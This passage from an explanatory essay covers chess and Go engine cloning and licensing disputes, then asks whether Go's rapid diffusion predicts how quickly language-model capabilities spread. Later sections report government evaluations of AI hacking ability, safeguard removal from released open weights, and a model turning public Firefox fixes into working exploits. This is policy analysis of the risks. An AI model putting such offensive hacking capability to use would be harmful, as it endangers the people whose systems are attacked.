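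Rajlich took the ban to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. In 2015 the commission found that the ICGA's rules did not provide a proper basis for a lifetime ban and warned the ICGA, but it did not decide whether Rajlich had copied Fruit. Despite the dispute, the German company ChessBase hired him to write the engines for Fritz 15 and Fritz 16. Klein assumes both were based on Rybka.

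A program can break a competition's rules without infringing copyright, because organisers can require more originality than the law does. They can disqualify a program for resembling another too closely even if its author rewrote every line.

### Engines built on Leela Chess Zero

Neural networks made originality harder to define, because a new engine could combine new weights with someone else's code. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page names two engines that caused arguments at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament. For Deus X, Albert Silver tried to save training time by starting from strong players' games instead of relying only on self-play. AllieStein combined Allie, an engine with its own search, with a separately trained network. Both engines used Ankan Banerjee's code for running Leela Chess Zero's network on graphics cards.

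TCEC responded with a rule that a neural-network engine must be unique in at least two of three parts: the network, the code that evaluates the network, and the search. AllieStein qualified because its network and search were unique. In September 2019 Alexander Lyashuk, who had led the rewriting of Leela Chess Zero, published diagrams of the engines' components in "My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules". That month AllieStein finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero in TCEC's top division.

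TCEC's rule is easy to apply if developers show their code, but it counts components regardless of the work behind them, so a new network counts as one whether it took a week or a year to train. Go organisers were sometimes more permissive. Under TCEC's division, the search would have been the only clearly new part of Rn, the runner-up at AI Ryusei in December 2018.

Fat Fritz, which ChessBase sold with its Fritz 17 software for about 60 euros, had even less new code. Klein, citing a public comparison of the source files, reports that ChessBase changed a few parameters, the program's name and the notice naming its authors. ChessBase's main contribution was a new network that had taken a lot of computing power to train, apparently mostly on existing games. The GPL allowed the company to sell this combination. Klein objected that his German copy never mentioned Leela Chess Zero, and he had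 assumed when he bought it that ChessBase had written the engine. He also doubted that the new network was better than the free ones.

### Stockfish against ChessBase

In February 2021 ChessBase released Fat Fritz 2 and advertised its new, larger network as the advance. The program combined that network with code from Stockfish, the leading free chess engine, which is also under the GPL. Stockfish's developers accused ChessBase of hiding the program's origin from customers and of failing to give them the information and source code that the licence required.

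In July 2021 the Stockfish developers declared that ChessBase had lost its licence to their code, and sued in Germany to stop it distributing the code. ChessBase did not accept that it had lost the licence. The developers had already obtained a recall of the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and an end to sales of Houdini 6, another program they said was derived from Stockfish.

The two sides settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed to stop selling products that contained Stockfish's code for a year, after which it could distribute the code again under the GPL. It also agreed to appoint a free-software compliance officer and to publish information about the free software in its products. The Stockfish developers showed that volunteers could enforce their licence against a company, but the case ended without a ruling on whether the GPL for an engine's code also covers a network that runs with it.

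A Go company that did the same with KataGo would face much weaker obligations. It could put a new network in the program, change the name and keep the source code secret, as long as it included the copyright notice. If it used Leela Zero's code instead, it would have to give its customers the source code. It could use either program's original weights for free.

### Engines, teams and private use

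There were more strong engines than teams that could have built one on their own. Six of the top eight programs at the 2020 Go AI World Championship relied on KataGo, so the eight represented at most three separate lines of development.

Some of the six teams may have been able to train a strong network from scratch and chosen not to waste money doing so. Others may have added a better search, as Rn did, or improved the weights, as hzy did later. Their results can show that they made a good program, but not whether they could have made one before KataGo's release.

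Licences also had little effect on who could use a superhuman engine. Even the GPL lets people run and modify a program privately, and it requires them to supply source code only if they distribute the program. A review website can therefore run a modified Leela Zero on its own server and send customers only the analysis. The related Affero GPL extends this requirement to programs that people use over a network, but Leela Zero does not use that licence. A national team can also study with a private version indefinitely. The 13-year-old who used an engine in an online tournament broke the competition's rules, but a free engine's licence would not have stopped her.

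## Whether Go predicts the spread of other AI capabilities

Sixteen months after AlphaGo Master's online games, anyone could download a superhuman Go program. It is tempting to expect other AI capabilities to spread in the same way. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Once DeepMind had published its method, many teams matched it within months.
2. The most advanced AI systems of today resemble Go programs in the ways that made this possible.
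3. Their capabilities will therefore spread about as quickly once the methods are known.

Today's most advanced AI systems are mostly large language models, which first learn to predict text and then train further on tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. Their capabilities have spread quickly, as superhuman Go play did. But if they spread for different reasons, the Go record is a poor guide to whether this will continue.

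### Matching humans and matching DeepMind

The argument's claim about Go is true of surpassing the best humans, which other programs did within seven months of the AlphaGo Zero paper, but false of matching DeepMind, which probably took them until 2020 or 2021.

"Many teams" is also an overstatement. The two teams that released superhuman programs in May 2018 belonged to Facebook and Tencent, which could spare thousands of machines. Several later tournament entrants built on weights that others had trained. Fine Art, the first strong rival, had started from the 2016 paper.

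The history of Go supports a narrower claim, that a competent team with a detailed paper and plenty of computing power could produce and release a superhuman program in about half a year. That is still fast, and this is the claim worth comparing with other kinds of AI.

### Conditions in Go and in language models

| Condition | Go, 2017–2019 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | none, only the rules | enormous amounts of text, plus specialist examples |
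| Training cost for followers | easily within a large company's means | leading developers can outspend followers tenfold |
| Measure of success | games won | many benchmarks, which often disagree |
| Hardware to run the result | one gaming card | several data-centre cards for the largest open models |
| The leader | stopped competing in May 2017 | still improving |

The rules of Go determine who won, but most of what people ask of a language model has no comparable test of success. The nearest equivalents are mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer and a model can learn by trial and error. Developers who are catching up should find these the easiest parts of the leading developer's work to repeat, since they need neither its data nor its human graders.

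Computing budgets differ more. Golaxy managed with a few dozen GPUs, while Facebook could lend its Go team 2,000 for two weeks. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

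The finished systems also differ in size. A Go network with 20 blocks, like ELF's, has about 24 million weights in its main layers (20 blocks × 2 layers × 256 × 256 × 9), while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 fills more than 300 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer card match the best models from a year or less earlier. In Go, volunteers were running ELF's network at home within two days of its release.

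Yet ordinary people use new language models sooner than they could use a superhuman Go program, because the leading developers sell access from the day of release, which DeepMind never did with AlphaGo. Consumer use was the last stage of diffusion in Go, but it often comes first with language models, while the weights are still on the developer's own servers. This difference greatly affects how followers catch up.

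The last row of the table weakens the analogy most. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 2,000 points between the match with Fan Hui and the AlphaGo Zero paper, and then DeepMind stopped. If it had kept gaining only 500 points a year, an open engine that reached AlphaGo Zero's level in October 2020 would still have been 1,500 points behind. Language-model developers are still improving their models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects, a newsletter by the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

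### GPT-3, reasoning models and AlphaFold

Other cases show how much the lag can vary, even where the developer explained its method.

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. GPT-3 mostly used its predecessor's design on a far larger scale, and the paper's main new finding was how much the scale helped. Other organisations had comparable models from May 2021. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, did not appear until May 2022, and researchers had to apply for its weights. BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, followed that summer, supported by €3 million from French research agencies.

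Meta built its replica of GPT-3 in 78 days, including 33 days of training, so the work itself took up only a small part of the two-year lag. The largest obstacle to replication was computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers who could keep such a large training run going. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion weights, which it trained on machines a cloud company lent it for free. Leela Zero's volunteers could divide their work more easily, because each volunteer's home computer could play training games on its own, while the machines training a large language model have to exchange results constantly.

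Having OpenAI's training code would not have sped up other groups much. By a rough estimate, EleutherAI's model would have come out two months earlier and Meta's two weeks earlier. Code helps a small team more than a large one, but both still need the machines and have to do most of the engineering themselves.

Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, spread much faster than superhuman Go play. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It published results and a general description, but not the training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights 130 days later, and 34 days after the full version of o1 came out in December. Several other laboratories also had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek then explained its method in a paper, so OpenAI could no longer keep the general approach secret. This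 shows that a follower can supply the recipe, as the leader, DeepMind, did in Go.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative. If that is roughly right, a much poorer laboratory could train R1 for the same reason translation engineers could train PhoenixGo. The important discovery was a training method that worked, and a single training run with it was not very expensive.

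AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is closer to Go in some respects, since the data are public and experiments give a clear measure of accuracy. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked. Nobody matched Master that quickly under similar conditions. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's method in May 2024 but initially withheld the code. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of a comparable model, Chai-1, in September, and MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November.

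| Capability, with date of first announcement | What its developer disclosed at first | First open release of something comparable | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | method, no code or weights | OPT-175B, by application | 23 months |
| Superhuman Go without human games, October 2017 | detailed method | ELF OpenGo | 6 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | detailed method, no code | Chai-1 | 4 months |
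| Reasoning models, September 2024 | results, little method | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

How prepared the followers were seems to explain these lags better than how much the leader disclosed. GPT-3 took the longest to match even though its method was published, while reasoning models had the least disclosure and tied for the shortest lag. GPT-3 came first among the language models, when few companies had engineers or spare machines for such a project. By 2024, DeepSeek and others had teams, software and earlier models ready to adapt. Still, four cases are too few to establish what matters most, and "comparable" means something different in each row.

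### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

Open-weight models are language models whose weights anyone can download. Most resemble PhoenixGo more than Leela Zero, since the developer supplies the finished network without everything needed to train it again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases, and none includes a full account of the training data. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is the nearest modern equivalent of the lag before an open release in Go.

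*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open model had improved on Kimi's score by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap therefore depends on the date of measurement and is smallest just after an open release. Among the other leading open models that Raschka lists, the gap at release ranged from 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, on 1 December 2026).

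Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model on their index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Their test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The score gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. It averaged 8 points, which a leader improving by 14 points a year gains in about seven months.

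Mozilla's figure comes from the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they would take a person. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so that ratio is worth

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

On one measure, the gap is wider for hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed the best open model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Results on individual tests can be very different. GLM-5.3 beat leading American models at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can hide the gap by quoting only its best benchmark, much as a Go company could improve its program's record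 by counting games only from the start of a winning run.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking problems and several simulated company networks. Breaking into the network it describes most fully requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short problems as closed models released four months before it. In the 32-step network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

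AISI warned in July that this result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made that spring. Open models have since repeated it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot's weights came out in November, about five months after the closed model, and AISI judges that this gap has broadly held. By then, the leading closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run.

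A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open model is. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That judgement is compatible with AISI's gap of four to seven months if the leading models improved a great deal in that time.

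### What public comparisons leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and a developer has a model before it releases it. DeepMind had beaten Fan Hui more than three months before anyone outside heard of it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores he uses earlier with private models, and Epoch AI adds that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable ones. The gap in what each side actually has is

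public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

If Anthropic had a model in-house for three months before release and Moonshot held its own for one, a public gap of 93 days would mean a real gap of about five months. Nobody outside the companies knows the true delays. Followers also wait, as Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. But the leader probably waits longer, since a company that is behind has more reason to hurry, and in that case the real gap is larger than the public one.

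The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models are four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, and open models seem to benefit more from this. Self-play ratings similarly overstated the strength of Go programs.

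AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly. That error seems small compared with the gap of eight to ten months on secret questions. On this evidence, the best open-weight models seem to be at least four months behind the models closed developers have released, and further behind those they have built but not released.

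### Catching up without a published method

The leading laboratories publish far less about their best models than DeepMind did about AlphaGo Zero, yet other developers catch up about as quickly as they did in Go. Something else must be helping them catch up, as the October 2017 paper did in Go.

Distillation, in which a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, partly explains how other AI capabilities spread. Because closed developers sell access to their models, a competitor can collect those answers without seeing the weights. Leela Zero benefited in a similar way from ELF's games, but only after Facebook had released ELF's network. AlphaGo's rivals could not do the same with its games because DeepMind released so few of them.

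Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates in its essay that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The essay's examples suggest that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold, but the estimate is weak and the examples measure the saving in different ways.

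Distillation passes on less ability to smaller networks. DeepSeek distilled R1 into networks of several sizes. On a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and the version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion version still scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. A follower that copies answers can therefore look nearly level on easy tests and be far behind on hard ones. It still needs to let its model learn by trial and error, which takes its own machines and specialised software.

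People and ideas also move between developers. Jin Xing learned his trade at large companies before he built Golaxy, and AI researchers now change laboratories in the same way. They take knowledge of what worked and, as Coulom said of AlphaGo, of the experiments that did not. But the richer laboratories also recruit, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Ideas also flow both ways, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and OpenAI is free to use them.

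Simply knowing that something is possible may have become more useful since 2017. A laboratory that already has a good language model, a large cluster and experienced engineers can start testing guesses about a rival's methods as soon as the rival announces a result. Interconnects distinguishes two ways of following a rival. DeepSeek made R1 by turning to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did, while Moonshot made Kimi K3 by applying known methods well on a larger scale. Neither needed OpenAI's recipe, though both may have used its models' answers.

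According to Epoch AI's essay, all this is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. The essay argues that followers can copy past discoveries, but that each copy needs a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader improves. On this view, distillation and imitation keep the gap to months but never close it, which matches the measurements so far.

### Cheaper computing and the leader's advantage

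Falling costs are the other common explanation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this fall. Cheaper chips and more efficient training methods lower the price of reaching any given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let every developer get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore tends to reach new capabilities first, even while its older ones become common.

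KataGo's cheap training run illustrates the access effect. The performance effect never appeared in Go because DeepMind did not use the better methods to build a stronger AlphaGo. Extra strength has almost no practical value once a program beats everyone, whereas a language model that can do harder work is worth more money.

Their account allows a rough check on how much falling costs can explain. Suppose that a leader spends R times as much as a follower, and that the same money buys e times as much effective computation each year. If both use equally good methods, the follower reaches the leader's old level after

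T = log R / log e years.

If spending differs tenfold and training efficiency triples each year, the lag T is 2.1 years. A four-month lag would require efficiency to improve a thousandfold each year, and a six-month lag would require a hundredfold. Nobody believes training improves that fast. However, the tenfold figure covers all spending on computing, and the difference for a single training run may be smaller. With a threefold difference, a four-month lag would still require a 27-fold improvement each year.

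Costs are therefore falling too slowly to explain on their own why the present gap is so small. Distillation and copied ideas must account for the rest, unless benchmarks overstate the followers' abilities by more than the secret tests suggest. If closed developers became much better at preventing distillation, the gap could widen even as computing kept getting cheaper. Something like this may already happen when they offer their best models only to a few selected customers.

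### The case for Go as a warning

Many dangers depend on how capable freely available systems are, even if the best systems are far ahead. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network, for example, only needs a model that can do it. Go is an alarming precedent for dangers of this kind. At the start of 2017, only one company had a program that no human could beat, and by May 2018 anyone could download one for free.

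The episode also shows that people can badly misjudge a barrier by looking at the resources the leader used. Pascutto's figure of 1,700 years on one graphics card was arithmetically sound, but followers did not have to repeat DeepMind's longer run because they settled at first for a program that was merely superhuman. People who say today that only a handful of companies can afford some dangerous capability are making a similar calculation.

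Language models strengthen the warning from Go in one respect. Developers who followed DeepMind in Go had a detailed paper to work from, and DeepMind had stopped developing its program. Developers of open-weight language models have less information and are trying to match companies that keep improving their systems, yet they still release comparable models within months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar systems circulate without safeguards. The gap is only four to seven months, which is little time to repair the world's software.

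### The case for Go as an exception

Superhuman Go play was unusually easy to copy. Training needed no data beyond the rules, a computer could score every game perfectly, and the trained network could run on a home computer. A developer that wants a model to do a lawyer's job or run a laboratory has none of these advantages. It has to obtain examples of good work, decide how to judge the results, and deal with the consequences of mistakes that no simulator catches.

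The similar lags may also be partly a coincidence. Go spread through a published method, while reasoning models spread through preparation, imitation and perhaps distillation, and two processes can each take six months for unrelated reasons. If the imbalance in computing power grows, or if leading laboratories use their own models to speed up research, today's four-month lag could become a year or two. The history of Go would not have predicted that change, because DeepMind did nothing to stay ahead after 2017.

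This objection is strong when the question is who will lead. Followers took years to match DeepMind even though it was no longer improving its Go programs, so the Go record gives no reason to think that a laboratory with a large budget will lose its advantage. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether others will reach a fixed level of danger. Of the features that made Go easy to copy, GPT-3 had only a published method, yet similar models were free to download just over two years later.

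The exception therefore concerns how fast capabilities spread more than whether they spread. Go is a reasonable guide to capabilities that can be practised on a computer, scored automatically and run cheaply, such as parts of hacking and mathematics. It is a poorer guide to work that depends on private data, long experiments or physical skill, for which GPT-3's two years may be the better precedent.

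### Publishing methods and releasing weights

If Go is a good precedent, a laboratory that publishes a complete method in effect gives other companies the capability within months and the public soon after, so it needs to consider misuse before publishing. If Go is an exception, withholding the paper achieves less than it seems to, because competitors have other ways to catch up. The developer then gains more by controlling who can use the model and watching for customers who buy answers in bulk to train a rival.

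*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent harm. Computer security researchers traditionally disclose software flaws so that the maker can fix them, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone at risk. A software company can send out a patch, but no similar fix would stop people from believing convincing fakes.

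Go can inform only part of that judgement. The only people put at risk by the publication of AlphaGo Zero were honest players in online tournaments, so the episode doesn't show whether publishing a capability helps attackers more than defenders. It does offer some evidence about what followers would have discovered on their own. Nobody is known to have matched Master in the nine months before DeepMind explained it, which suggests that withholding a method can delay others. Reasoning models and AlphaFold 2 suggest that the delay is shorter once other teams are well prepared. DeepMind now reportedly holds back some of its papers for six months, which is about as long as the whole current gap between leaders and followers.

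Releasing weights is harder to undo than publishing a paper. Someone who reads about a method still has to pay for a training run, while released weights can be used the same day. AISI lists benefits of releasing weights, including private use, low cost and safety research that outsiders could not otherwise do. It also points out that users can remove a released model's safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Facebook did not face this problem with ELF, because the worst misuse of it was cheating at Go.

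Z.ai tried a middle course with GLM-5.3. In August 2026, according to Axios, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled settings. By October the model was the leading open-weight system for hacking. That month Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Published fixes have always given attackers a clue, but defenders could once count on few people having the skill to use it before users got the update.
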